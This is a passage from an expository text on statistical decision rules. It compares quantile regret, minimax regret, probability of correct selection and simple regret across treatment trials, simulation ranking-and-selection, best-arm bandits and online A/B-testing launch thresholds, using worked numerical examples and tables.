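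Quantile regret can also fail to distinguish between rules. Someone who tosses a fair coin errs half the time in every state, so for any λ above one half the coin has a maximum quantile regret of zero, and no rule can do better, however much data it uses. For λ below one half, Manski and Tetenov prove that no rule can achieve zero when the possible effects run continuously from harmful to beneficial. If the possible effects exclude an interval around zero and the data are precise enough, some rules do achieve zero regret, and all rules with error probabilities below λ tie. The criterion then resembles an ordinary power calculation with the same cap on both kinds of error.

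### When every rule has the same maximum regret

The ties are more serious when the decision maker cares about a quantile of individual outcomes, such as median survival. In an earlier example of this problem, the empirical success rule had the same maximum regret as a coin toss. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* proves that, for outcomes between 0 and 1 and samples from both treatments, every rule has a maximum regret of 1, the worst possible value, at any sample size and for any quantile below the very top. If the decision maker already knows the quantile for the standard treatment, a rule that ignores the data still minimizes maximum regret. Never adopting the new treatment is the only minimax-regret rule when the known quantile is above one half, and always adopting it is a minimax-regret rule when the known quantile is below one half.

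Regret can be large even when errors are rare, because a small change in probabilities can make a quantile jump. Suppose treatment A fails in 49.9% of patients and treatment B fails in all of them. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, and a doctor judges treatments by their median outcome, which is 1 for A. If the doctor's rule selects A after 99% of trials and B after the other 1%, patients have a 0.99 × 49.9% + 1% = 50.4% chance of failure. Their median outcome is then 0, so regret is 1. A larger trial makes errors rarer, but regret can still be 1 if A's failure rate is even closer to 50%.

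This calculation combines the luck of the trial with the luck of the patient, which suits someone choosing once for a single person, such as the paper's traveller who books one of two hotels after reading some ratings. The paper's alternative is to take the quantile separately for each sample and then average over samples. Regret in the example then falls to 0.01, but the tie remains. If A fails in 49.9% of patients and B in 50.1%, their medians are 1 and 0, and no trial of ordinary size can reliably tell them apart. Since A and B might be the other way round, any rule will err about half the time or more in one of the two cases. Its maximum regret is therefore at least about one half, which a coin toss achieves. Errors in near-ties have little effect on average outcomes, but they can affect quantiles as much as any other error.

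Most states are nothing like this. If A fails in 30% of patients and B in 80%, a doctor with data from 100 patients on each treatment will almost always choose A and have no regret, while a doctor who tosses a coin has a median outcome of 0 and a regret of 1. Despite this difference, the two rules have similar maximum regrets. A decision maker with this goal therefore needs a prior, or a state space that excludes near-ties, to use the data at all.

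### Effects that unlimited data cannot settle

Ties also arise for ordinary averages when even unlimited data would leave a range of possible effects, which econometricians call the *identified set*. Yata (2021), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, studied a programme in Burkina Faso that scored 293 villages and built schools in the 132 with the highest scores. Yata asked whether to build schools in the top 20% of the remaining villages. No village with such a low score had received a school, so Yata had to assume a limit on how fast enrolment could change with the score. For plausible limits, the minimax-regret rule was not to build, because the schools would not have been cost-effective.

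The biased blood-pressure trial has the same structure, with *b* again the largest possible difference between the drug's effect on participants and its effect on future patients. If the drug has no effect on participants, its effect on future patients could be as high as +*b* or as low as −*b*. A rule that leads doctors to adopt the drug more often does better in the first case and worse in the second. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every decision rule is therefore admissible, even one under which doctors adopt the drug only if participants did badly on it.

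Maximum regret does rule out most of these, but not all. Let *b* be 5 mmHg and keep the standard error at 2 mmHg, so that any minimax-regret rule must randomize and the lowest attainable maximum regret is *b*/2, or 2.5 mmHg. Yata's rule attains it by treating a fraction that rises smoothly with the estimate, here Φ(*x*/3.45). Montiel Olea and colleagues found another rule that attains it, with a fraction that rises in a straight line from zero at −ρ to one at +ρ, where

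$$\rho=b\,\bigl[1-2\,\Phi(-\rho/s)\bigr]$$

In the example, ρ is 4.93 mmHg. Any weighted average of the two rules does equally well, so infinitely many rules tie. Under these criteria, unlike under squared regret, tossing a weighted coin to choose one treatment for the whole population works as well as splitting the population between treatments.

The empirical success rule is only slightly worse here, with a maximum regret of about 2.8 mmHg, but this rises with more data, reaching 4.5 mmHg with 10,000 patients. If the drug slightly raises blood pressure in participants but would lower it by 4.6 mmHg in future patients, doctors will reject the drug almost every time after a large trial but sometimes adopt it by luck after a small one.

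Montiel Olea and colleagues propose choosing among the tied rules by picking the one that randomizes over the narrowest range of estimates. They prove that the straight-line rule is the only one that does this among minimax-regret rules of a natural symmetric form. Because ρ is always smaller than *b*, doctors split patients only when the estimated range of effects, from *x* − *b* to *x* + *b*, includes both benefit and harm. The straight-line rule also often has lower regret. If the drug lowers participants' blood pressure by 5 mmHg, the highest regret over all possible effects on future patients is 0.77 mmHg for the straight-line rule and 1.05 mmHg for the smooth one.

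The same formula shows how much bias a result can withstand. With an estimate of 1 mmHg, a bias of just over 1 mmHg could reverse the sign of the effect, but the straight-line rule still supports giving everyone the drug unless the bias could exceed 2.6 mmHg. With an estimate of 3 mmHg, the limit is about 3.5 mmHg.

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, applied squared regret to the same problem. Their rule has the same logit form as the earlier one, but it replaces the constant 1.23 with a number that shrinks as the possible bias grows and is about 0.39 in this example. The table shows the share of patients who would get the drug under each rule.

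| Estimated effect | Squared regret, no bias | Squared regret, bias up to 5 mmHg | Ordinary regret, smooth rule, same bias | Ordinary regret, straight-line rule, same bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mmHg | 77% | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| 3 mmHg | 98% | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| 5 mmHg | 99.8% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| 7 mmHg | over 99.9% | 94% | 98% | 100% |

Squaring regret removes the tie, because against the hardest prior only one fraction of patients to treat minimizes expected squared regret at each estimate. But it also means doctors must always withhold the drug from some patients. At an estimate of 7 mmHg, they would withhold it from 6% of patients, even though a bias of 5 mmHg could not turn that estimate into a harmful effect.

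## Picking the best of many alternatives: simulation and bandit problems

In the trials discussed so far, the investigators mostly fixed the number of patients on each treatment in advance. An engineer who compares factory layouts by computer simulation can instead run a promising layout thousands of times, drop a poor one after ten runs, and stop at any point. But runs take time, and Li, Gao and Shi (2022), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures*, mention a turbine-blade simulation that can take several days.

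Two fields study how to sample many noisy alternatives and then pick one. *Ranking and selection* comes from statistics and is used mostly in simulation, while *best-arm identification* belongs to machine learning. Researchers in both fields have mainly judged procedures by how often they pick the best alternative, but they also use expected regret. Simulation researchers call the expected regret of the final choice the *expected opportunity cost*, and bandit researchers call it *simple regret*.

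### Correct selection and the indifference zone

The *probability of correct selection* is the chance that the alternative picked is the best one. Suppose the engineer runs each of two layouts *n* times and picks the one with the higher average output. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ and the true averages differ by *d*, a 95% probability of correct selection requires

$$n=2\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2\approx 5.4\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

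runs of each layout. That is 541 runs if *d* is a tenth of σ and about 54,100 if it is a hundredth. No fixed number of runs is enough for every possible difference.

The statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed a way around this in 1954. The user chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. The procedure must then find the best alternative with a set probability, such as 95%, whenever it is at least δ better than the rest. Cases with a smaller lead fall in the *indifference zone*, which the guarantee does not cover, just as a power calculation leaves out small effects.

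Expected regret does not require an indifference zone. In the normal model with two options, its maximum is 0.170 times the standard error of the estimated difference. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of picking the better option when the true difference is at least δ requires a standard error of δ/1.645, which also limits expected regret to about 0.103δ. Expected regret peaks at a true difference of 0.46δ, inside the indifference zone, where Bechhofer's guarantee does not apply. At a difference of δ, it is only 0.05δ.

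A related criterion is the *probability of good selection*, the chance of picking an alternative within δ of the best. With two alternatives, a guarantee of good selection is equivalent to Bechhofer's, because either choice is good when the two are within δ of each other. With three, it can apply where Bechhofer's does not. Suppose the second-best layout is δ/2 behind the best and the third is 10δ behind. Bechhofer's guarantee doesn't apply because the best layout's lead is less than δ, even though picking the third would lose 10δ. A guarantee of good selection does apply, but it treats a loss of 10δ the same as a loss of 2δ.

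A limit on expected regret also limits the chance of a bad selection. If expected regret is at most *r*, the chance of losing more than δ is at most *r*/δ, since otherwise those losses alone would push the average above *r*. The reverse holds only if the possible losses have a known limit, because a 5% chance of a bad selection could mean a 5% chance of an enormous loss.

Chick (2003), in *Expected Opportunity Cost Guarantees and Indifference Zone Selection Procedures*, gave the first selection procedure that guarantees a limit on expected opportunity cost. Chick and Wu (2005), in *Selection Procedures with Frequentist Expected Opportunity Cost Bounds*, argue that this measure makes more sense in business. In their two-stage procedure, the engineer first runs each alternative a few times to estimate its variance, then continues until the number of runs is proportional to that variance. Rinott's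 widely used 1978 procedure for correct selection works the same way but with a different constant of proportionality, so here the criterion affects the total amount of data but not its division among the alternatives.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) describes the probability of correct selection as suited to highly specialized or high-stakes decisions where anything short of the best is a failure. High stakes alone are a weak reason to use this criterion, because regret already grows with the stakes. It fits better when the second-best choice is worth nothing, as in a bet on which horse will win a race.

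### Which alternative to sample next

When the budget is fixed, the engineer can pick the alternative with the best average once the budget is used up. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) explains that the hard part is dividing the budget among the alternatives. The two criteria can lead to different divisions.

Write Δᵢ for how far rival *i* is behind the best alternative, and *V*ᵢ for the variance of the estimated difference between them. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, use an upper bound on expected regret that adds up the rivals one by one:

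$$\sum_i \Delta_i\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{V_i}}\right)$$

Removing the factor Δᵢ from each term of the bound on expected regret gives a bound on the error probability. One more sample of rival *i* therefore reduces the regret bound by Δᵢ times as much as it reduces the error bound. Minimizing the regret bound thus gives more weight to rivals far below the best than minimizing the error bound does.

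Suppose one rival is 1 point behind the best and another is 3 points behind, and both have had the same number of equally noisy samples. The table shows the value of one more sample of the distant rival divided by the value of one more sample of the close one.

| Standard error of each estimated difference | To reduce error probability | To reduce expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 3.31 |
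| 1.5 | 0.51 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

At a standard error of 1.5, an engineer who wants fewer errors should sample the close rival next, while one who wants less regret should sample the distant one. With a little over twice as much data, the standard error falls to 1 and both engineers should sample the close rival. Each number in the last column is three times the one in the middle column, but both shrink towards zero as the distant rival becomes less likely to rank first.

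Li and colleagues report a general result from 2017 by Gao and others, that with a very large budget the same division is best for both criteria. If α is each alternative's share of the samples and *b* is the best alternative, the conditions for normal data are

$$\frac{\alpha_b^2}{\sigma_b^2}=\sum_{i\ne b}\frac{\alpha_i^2}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \frac{\Delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2/\alpha_i+\sigma_b^2/\alpha_b}\ \text{ equal for all rivals } i$$

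In the example, the best alternative and the close rival would each get nearly half the samples, and the distant rival about 3%. Li and colleagues prove that three simple step-by-step procedures, two designed for correct selection and one for opportunity cost, end up with this division.

The result is less useful for small budgets, because the engineer has to estimate the true gaps from the same data. Goldberger and Rudi cite studies in which procedures of this kind did worse than equal sampling when there were few samples.

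### Why a 39% error rate can be optimal

Neither the probability of correct selection nor expected opportunity cost determines how much data to collect. The usual approaches require the user to fix a budget or a level of precision in advance. Chick and colleagues instead minimize the cost of sampling plus the expected opportunity cost, an approach known as the *economics of selection*.

In the main example, a firm compares a new option, whose average payoff is unknown, with an existing one worth exactly zero. Each observation costs 1, say a dollar, and has a standard deviation of 100,000. The firm's prior belief about the new option's average payoff is a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 44,721, which makes it as informative as five observations. The firm must choose the number of observations, *n*, in advance.

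With no data, the firm's expected regret is 0.399 × 44,721 = $17,841. After *n* observations, the sampling cost and the remaining expected regret add up to

$$n+17{,}841\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+5}}\right)$$

The total is lowest at 207 observations, with $207 spent on sampling and $212 of expected regret. (The paper prints the square root of the prior standard deviation where the calculation needs the standard deviation itself, which is the only version in dollars. It also calls the total of $418.6 a worst case, but it is an average over the firm's prior.)

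If the new option is in fact worth $2,000, the firm will pick the wrong one 39% of the time. With 207 observations the standard error is about $6,950, so a difference of $2,000 is hard to see. By the usual standard of 5%, the experiment is far too small, but the costs show why the firm should not buy more data:

| Observations | Sampling cost | Error probability | Expected regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
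| 0 (coin toss) | $0 | 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 62 | $62 | 44% | $875 | $937 |
| 207 | $207 | 39% | $774 | $981 |
| 6,764 | $6,764 | 5% | $100 | $6,864 |

Cutting the error probability to 5% would cost more than three times the $2,000 the firm would lose by choosing wrongly. A firm that knew the difference was $2,000 but not which option was better should buy even less data, about 62 observations.

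The firm buys 207 because it expects a larger difference. Under its prior, the chance of a difference of at most $2,000 is below 4%. If the difference is $20,000, the firm errs 0.2% of the time. Averaged over the prior, its error probability is about 5%.

The result depends heavily on measuring payoffs and sampling costs in the same unit. Suppose the $2,000 were a daily profit and the firm would use its choice for 1,000 days. Each mistake would then cost 1,000 times as much. The best sample size would be about 6,670 observations, with an error probability of about 5% at a difference of $2,000 a day.

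If the firm decides after each observation whether to continue, the expected total falls from $419 to about $190. It then needs about 119 observations on average, but the number varies widely, with a standard deviation of 164. *Sequential Sampling with Economics of Selection Procedures* describes this as an option to learn before choosing.

Chick and colleagues show that under this best stopping rule, the firm should demand stronger evidence to stop early than to stop late, so the confidence level is not fixed. After a few observations, the difference could still be very large, so a mistake could be expensive. If the estimate is still close to zero after several hundred observations, the difference is probably small, and the firm should accept a higher risk of error.

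### The same trade-off without a prior

A firm with no prior can minimize the worst-case total instead. The highest expected regret is 0.170 standard errors, so with a cost of *c* per observation, the worst-case total and the best sample size are

$$c\,n+\frac{0.170\,\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad n^*=\left(\frac{0.170\,\sigma}{2c}\right)^{2/3}$$

In the example, this gives 416 observations and a worst-case total of $1,249. At the best sample size, the worst-case regret is always twice the sampling cost. Unlike in the test-and-roll experiments discussed earlier, the worst case is finite, because an observation costs the same however bad the option is.

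Regret peaks at a difference of about $3,700, where the firm errs 23% of the time. If observations cost less, the firm can buy a larger sample and regret peaks at a smaller difference, but the firm still errs 23% of the time at that peak.

The error probability in the worst state can fall only if the firm excludes small differences. If it ignores differences below $2,000, it should accept a 5% error probability in the worst state when an observation costs about 2.5 cents. The firm with the prior should buy enough data to reach 5% at $2,000 only if an observation costs less than about a tenth of a cent. The right error rate therefore depends on the price of data and the firm's beliefs, neither of which affects a conventional 5% rule.

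If the variance is unknown and has no upper limit, the worst-case total is infinite for the two-stage procedures that Chick and colleagues study. The firm must either set a limit on the variance or estimate it from a first batch of observations.

### Testing the procedures against each other

Researchers have long compared procedures designed for the two criteria. Chick and Inoue (2001) objected in *New Two-Stage and Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best Simulated System* that standard indifference-zone procedures do not account for opportunity cost and treat every system as equally expensive to simulate. Branke, Chick and Schmidt (2007) extensively tested classical, Bayesian and heuristic procedures in *Selecting a Selection Procedure*. The 2026 paper adds the price of data to the comparison.

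In one setting, the best of five alternatives is $10,000 better than each of the other four, and single observations have a standard deviation of $100,000. Chick and colleagues varied the price of an observation from 1/16 of a dollar to $64 and ran each procedure 1,000 times. They set Rinott's procedure to find the best alternative with 90% probability whenever that alternative led by at least $10,000.

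Even with known variances, that guarantee takes about 676 observations per alternative, or 3,380 in total. At the lowest price this costs about $211, which is good value. At the highest price, $64 per observation, it costs about $216,000, although picking an alternative at random would lose only $8,000 on average. If the budget is instead fixed at $3,200, it buys 51,200 observations at the lowest price but only 50 at the highest, which is just the first batch of ten per alternative.

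The economic procedures used smaller samples as the price of sampling rose, and so made more errors. No procedure had the lowest total cost in every setting, but a two-stage version that used the estimated variances did reasonably well in all of them.

A fully sequential version did well when the best alternative was the least noisy, but stopped too early when the best was the noisiest. When observations cost very little, its total cost could be higher than that of a standard sequential procedure for correct selection. Its stopping rule is based only on the benefit of the next observation, which can be tiny even when a hundred more would be worth their cost. A poor stopping rule can therefore make a procedure with the right objective do worse than one with the wrong objective.

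### When misidentification and simple regret agree

Best-arm identification takes its vocabulary from slot machines, once known as one-armed bandits. An *arm* is an alternative and a *pull* is one observation of it. In the classic bandit problem, the player wants high rewards from all the pulls, but in best-arm identification only the final choice matters.

*Box Thirding* (Hwang and Park, 2026) describes three ways to judge that choice. The *misidentification probability* is the chance of not picking the best arm, *simple regret* is the expected loss, and the third measure is the chance of losing more than a tolerance ε. The next table compares them for two arms with a standard deviation of 1 and equal numbers of pulls.

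| Total pulls | Difference of 0.3: misidentification | Difference of 0.3: simple regret | Worst case: misidentification | Worst case: simple regret | Worst case: chance of losing more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 0.0013 | 0.0004 | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.16 |
| 1,600 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.5 | 0.0085 | 0.02 |

At a fixed difference *d*, misidentification and simple regret both fall exponentially with the number of pulls *T*, roughly as exp(−*d*²*T*/8). The same holds with more arms. Each mistake costs at least the smallest gap between the best arm and another, and at most the largest, so

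$$\Delta_{\min}\Pr(\text{error})\;\le\;\text{simple regret}\;\le\;\Delta_{\max}\Pr(\text{error})$$

With fixed gaps, these two constants don't affect the exponential rate, so a procedure that reduces errors as fast as possible also reduces regret as fast as possible.

However, Goldberger (2026) shows in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* that with three or more arms, no procedure that eventually finds the best arm achieves the ideal rate in every state. The ideal rate is that of a player who knows the true averages and divides the pulls in the best fixed proportions. Every procedure of this kind has a state where its rate is at most 85% of the ideal with three arms, or at most 71% with five. By the inequality above, the same limits apply to simple regret.

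Misidentification probability and simple regret behave differently when the gap shrinks as the budget grows. If *d* = *h*/√*T* for a fixed *h*, the misidentification probability is Φ(−*h*/2), which does not depend on *T*. Simple regret is *h*Φ(−*h*/2)/√*T*, which halves when the budget quadruples. Hirano and Porter's large-sample theorem uses this scaling of the gap.

The shrinking gaps are often the more useful guide in practice. With a gap of 0.3 and 1,600 pulls, the chance of an error is one in a billion, so how fast it is still falling has little practical importance. When errors are common enough to matter, the gap is usually about the size of the standard error, and the two measures then lead to different conclusions.

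### More arms than pulls

The chance of losing more than ε also falls exponentially, even in the worst case, but someone has to choose ε. Simple regret avoids the choice by adding up that chance over every possible tolerance:

$$\text{simple regret}=\int_0^\infty \Pr(\text{loss}>\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

A bound that holds for every ε therefore also gives a bound on simple regret.

Using a tolerance makes the biggest difference when there are more arms than pulls. Suppose a magazine has 10,000 captions for a cartoon and can collect only 1,000 ratings. At least 90% of the captions get no rating, so the chance of missing the best one is at least 90% unless the editors have other information. But if 100 captions are nearly as good as the best, the chance that none of them is among 1,000 captions picked at random is below 1 in 10,000.

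The magazine still has to recognize a good caption from noisy ratings. Hwang and Park separate two ways of losing more than ε. Either no arm within ε/2 of the best remains a candidate, or the player picks an arm more than ε/2 worse than the best remaining candidate. They prove that the probability of each falls exponentially with the budget. In tests on data from the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest, their algorithm had lower simple regret than existing methods when ratings were scarce.

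Adding arms that are almost as good as the best makes misidentification more likely, because choosing any of them counts as an error, but it can make a large loss less likely. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) analyses *sequential halving*, in which the player pulls all remaining arms equally often in each round and then discards the worse half. In its analysis, the chance of discarding too many good arms in a round falls faster when more arms are within ε/2 of the best.

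### When to stop pulling

In *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, Harding and Kandasamy (2025) add a cost *c* per pull to either the misidentification probability or the simple regret. A mistake counts as 1 under misidentification probability, whatever the gap between the best arm's mean and the chosen arm's, but only as the gap itself under simple regret.

For two arms with a standard deviation of σ, they show that a player who knows the gap but not which arm is better gains little from sampling if the gap is below

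$$\sqrt{\sigma^2c}\ \text{ for misidentification, or }\ (\sigma^2c)^{1/3}\ \text{ for simple regret}$$

With σ = 1 and *c* = 0.0001, these limits are 0.01 and 0.046. A player who minimizes misidentification will therefore keep sampling to detect much smaller differences.

In practice, the player does not know the gap. Under Harding and Kandasamy's algorithm, called DBCARE, the player pulls every remaining arm once per round and drops any arm whose average is clearly below the leader's. If no clear winner emerges, the player stops at a cap and takes the arm with the best average. For two arms, the caps are

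$$\frac{1}{2ec}\ \text{ for misidentification, and }\ \frac{3}{2e}\left(\frac{\sigma}{c}\right)^{2/3}\ \text{ for simple regret}$$

where *e* ≈ 2.718. At the same cost as before, that is 1,839 pulls of each arm or 256.

Suppose the true difference is 0.05. Under the misidentification version, the player usually reaches the cap, spends 0.368 on pulls and errs about 6% of the time. Under the regret version, the player spends 0.051 on pulls and errs about 29% of the time, with an expected regret of 0.014. If a mistake loses the player 0.05, the player loses more than seven times as much under the misidentification version as by choosing the worse arm for certain.

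Harding and Kandasamy simulated two arms that differed by 0.05 to 2, using 100,000 runs at each setting. They compared DBCARE with fixed budgets of 10 and 500 pulls and procedures that stop at 90% or 99% confidence. Each conventional method did badly over some range of differences. With 10 pulls, simple regret can reach 0.11. With 500 pulls, the player spends 0.05 even when the difference is obvious after 20. The confidence-based procedures did badly when the difference was small. They could run for up to 100,000 pulls, which would cost 10.

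DBCARE did well across the whole range, but a simpler, fixed design has a better worst case. The worst-case formula for two unknown arms gives 71 pulls of each, with a total cost of at most 0.043. DBCARE's total cost can reach about 0.066, because its cap on pulls is higher and it rarely stops early when the difference between the arms is small. DBCARE has the advantage when the difference is large. If the arms differ by 2, the player can usually stop after about 13 pulls of each, less than a fifth as many as the fixed design requires.

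Harding and Kandasamy also used results from a trial of secukinumab, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, in which 237 patients were divided among five treatment groups. They treated the observed results as the true ones and simulated new trials from them. None of the other methods beat DBCARE at every cost tested.

When patients were scored by how much they improved, the two best groups averaged 0.230 and 0.227. Telling those two apart with 95% probability would take tens of thousands of patients in each group, and picking the wrong one would lower the average score by only 0.003. The worst group averaged 0.102, so choosing it would lower the score by 0.128, more than 40 times as much, yet both mistakes count equally toward the misidentification probability.

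## Online product experiments: average regret over many tests

Internet companies run *A/B tests*, which compare two versions of a web page or app by showing each to a randomly chosen group of users. Microsoft runs over 10,000 such experiments a year on its search engine Bing, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of a 2020 textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu. A doctor choosing between two drugs rarely has a credible prior for the difference between them, but a company with thousands of past tests can estimate one from the effects of similar changes. The company can then look for the rule with the lowest Bayes regret instead of guarding against the worst case.

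### When to launch a change

Suppose a streaming service measures each change by its effect θ on viewing, in minutes per subscriber per month. Over many past tests, the true effects followed a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*. A new test gives an estimate *X* with standard error *s*. As in the blood-pressure trial with a sceptical prior, the expected effect is then an average of *X* and *m*, weighted in proportion to 1/*s*² and 1/*v*. Bayes regret is lowest if the company launches whenever this is positive, which means

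$$X>-\frac{m\,s^2}{v}$$

With *m* = 0 this is the empirical success rule. If the typical change is slightly harmful, *m* is negative and the threshold rises above zero. If true effects have a mean of −1 minute and a standard deviation of 5, and the estimate has a standard error of 4, the company should launch when the estimate exceeds 0.64 minutes. A one-sided 5% test would require an estimate above 6.6 minutes.

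Launching also costs something, because engineers have to finish the code and maintain it. Let *k* be this cost, converted into minutes of viewing. The company should now launch only if the expected effect exceeds *k*, or

$$X>k+(k-m)\,\frac{s^2}{v}$$

A company without a prior would use only the first term, because the worst-case argument for a zero threshold also applies to the net effect θ − *k*. The second term comes from the prior and grows with *s*², so no single launch cost gives the same threshold as a significance test at every sample size. The next table uses the same prior and a launch cost of 2 minutes.

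| Standard error | Threshold, no launch cost | Threshold, launch cost of 2 | Threshold, one-sided 5% test | Test level that matches the launch cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 16% |
| 8 | 2.6 | 9.7 | 13.2 | 11% |

In the most precise test, the 5% rule is too lenient because a gain of 1.7 minutes is statistically significant but smaller than the 2 minutes needed to justify the change.

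### Thresholds at Netflix

Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, fitted normal priors to three groups of tests at Netflix. They prove that for any prior, and any utility that rises with the effect, the best rule is a cut-off on the p-value. A company can therefore keep its existing software and change only the cut-off. For one group, with 5 million users in a test and no launch cost, the best cut-off was closer to 50% than to 5%.

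For a 5% threshold to be right, they found, the launch cost would have to be about nine times the average effect, which they roughly convert into a year's work for several engineers or data scientists. They consider that realistic for some ideas but not for others. Without a launch cost, the company would have to weigh losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. In their simulations, a cut-off of 1.96 standard errors gave up as much as 80% of the attainable gain, depending on the number of ideas and users.

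Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) similarly found the 5% rule far from optimal in Amazon's supply chain and recommended setting the threshold from data. Both groups measure effects in a business metric, so their results depend on how accurately that metric can be converted to money. Sudijono and colleagues admit that this conversion is often noisy and that some costs, such as the product's growing complexity, are hard to measure.

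### Many small tests or a few large ones

A known prior also helps a company divide its users among tests. Suppose the streaming service has enough users for one test with a standard error of 1 minute. With the same prior and no costs, testing one idea and using the Bayes rule to decide whether to launch it gains 1.5 minutes on average. Splitting the users among 100 ideas raises each standard error to 10 minutes, but the total average gain rises to 48 minutes. The total peaks at about 57 minutes with roughly 300 ideas. With 10,000 ideas it falls below 0.02 minutes, because each standard error is then 100 minutes, the launch threshold is 400 minutes, and almost no idea passes.

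This calculation assumes an unlimited supply of equally good ideas. Under the same assumption, Sudijono and colleagues calculate that Netflix should run several orders of magnitude more tests than it does. Including a fixed cost per test lowers the optimal number of tests, but in their examples it is still at least several times the current number. They acknowledge that the average idea might get worse if Netflix needed so many more ideas.

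The answer also depends on how common very large effects are. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, studied about 1,505 experiments at Bing, where a typical test lasted a week and had about 20 million users. They fitted a Student's t-distribution, which resembles the normal but can have much fatter tails, and estimated between 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, which means tails so fat that the variance is infinite. Such a company should use "lean" testing, with many small experiments, because a small sample is enough to detect the huge successes that supply most of the gain. With thinner tails, a small test may be nearly useless because its result cannot outweigh the prior, and a few large tests can be better. But Sudijono and colleagues find that lean testing is also best for a wide range of normal priors.

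*The inequality of A/B testing* quotes an estimate by Azevedo and colleagues that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's past gains. In the textbook's example, one engineer spent a few days changing how Bing displayed advertisements, an idea that had gone untried for months, and the change was worth over $100 million a year. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) also points to fat tails at Facebook and eBay.

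Fat tails also change which results deserve a launch. Suppose 98% of changes have effects with a standard deviation of 1 minute and 2% have effects with a standard deviation of 20, all centred on zero. A normal prior with the same overall variance has a standard deviation of 3. With a standard error of 4, the two priors lead to very different expectations:

| Estimated effect | Expected effect, normal prior | Expected effect, fat-tailed prior |
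|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 19.2 |

Under the fat-tailed prior, a moderate estimate is probably noise and a very large one is probably real. With no launch cost, the threshold is zero under both priors. With a launch cost of 2 minutes, it is 5.6 minutes under the normal prior and 11.3 under the fat-tailed one. The 11.3-minute threshold is 2.8 standard errors, which is stricter than a 5% test, so lean testing doesn't always go with a lenient threshold. Azevedo and colleagues don't address this case because their model leaves out implementation costs, as *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) points out.

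### Scoring rules on past tests

A company could also apply several decision rules to its old tests and add up what each would have gained. Using the test estimates for this badly overstates the gains, because the company launches changes partly on lucky noise and then counts the luck as gain. In the streaming example with a standard error of 4, launching every change with a positive estimate gains 1.1 minutes per test on average, but the estimates for the launched changes add up to 2.1 minutes per test. Statisticians call this bias the *winner's curse*. Running more tests of the same size doesn't reduce it.

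Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, remove this bias by splitting the users in each old test into several groups. They apply the rule to all but one group, measure the chosen version's performance on the remaining group, and repeat until each group has been left out once. Their estimate is slightly pessimistic because the rule has less data than it would in practice, but using more groups reduces this pessimism.

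The researchers tried the method on 123 past tests at Netflix. The company wanted to raise a long-term business metric that hardly moves during a test, so it based launches on a more sensitive substitute. Its existing rule was to launch the version with the largest statistically significant gain in that substitute. One alternative applied the same rule to a new substitute. A second picked the version with the largest gain in the new substitute, provided that either substitute showed a significant gain. The researchers estimated that the second alternative would have increased the cumulative gain by 33%, and Netflix adopted it. It was far ahead of the first alternative in the naive calculation but about level with it in the corrected one.

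All three rules required significance, so the result is not evidence for abandoning that requirement. As a next step, Chou and colleagues propose using the method to compare significance thresholds directly. The p-values for their own 33% figure were between 0.07 and 0.09, so under a strict 5% rule they would have kept the old procedure. They recommended the change anyway because the likely gain was large and the cost modest.

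### When most changes do nothing

Launching a change that has no effect causes regret only if launching has a cost. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, tested how much this cost matters. They simulated 5,000 experiments with up to 1,000 users in each group. In 70% of cases the change had no effect, and in the rest the effects followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation 0.2 times that of the outcome between users. The loss from a wrong decision was the size of the effect, and every launch added a further loss of *k*.

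In one procedure, *expected-loss stopping*, the company collects data until the expected regret of the better option falls below a tolerance, then picks that option. The other procedures required more evidence before a launch. Some used the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data if the change has an effect divided by the probability of the data if it has none.

When launches cost nothing, expected-loss stopping had the lowest regret, but it led to a launch in about half of all experiments, including many where the change did nothing. A rule that required a Bayes factor above 2 led to a launch in about 18%. It had lower regret than expected-loss stopping once the launch cost *k* exceeded about 0.003, which is only 2% of the average size of a real effect. At higher launch costs, stricter rules had the lowest regret.

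The original lead was only about 0.001 at zero launch cost. This follows from the crossover at 0.003, because each launch adds *k* to the total and the launch rates are 50% and 18%. The result is not an argument against minimizing regret, because expected-loss stopping ignores *k*. With a launch cost of 0.003, a company that knew this prior and had data from all 1,000 users in each group should launch only if the estimate exceeds about 0.03, or two-thirds of a standard error. The threshold is about ten times the launch cost because a small positive estimate most likely comes from a change that does nothing. Leaving out a small cost can therefore distort the decision considerably, and Schultzberg and Frånberg doubt that the cost is zero for new features or anything that competes for space in an app.

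### Where more data are worth collecting

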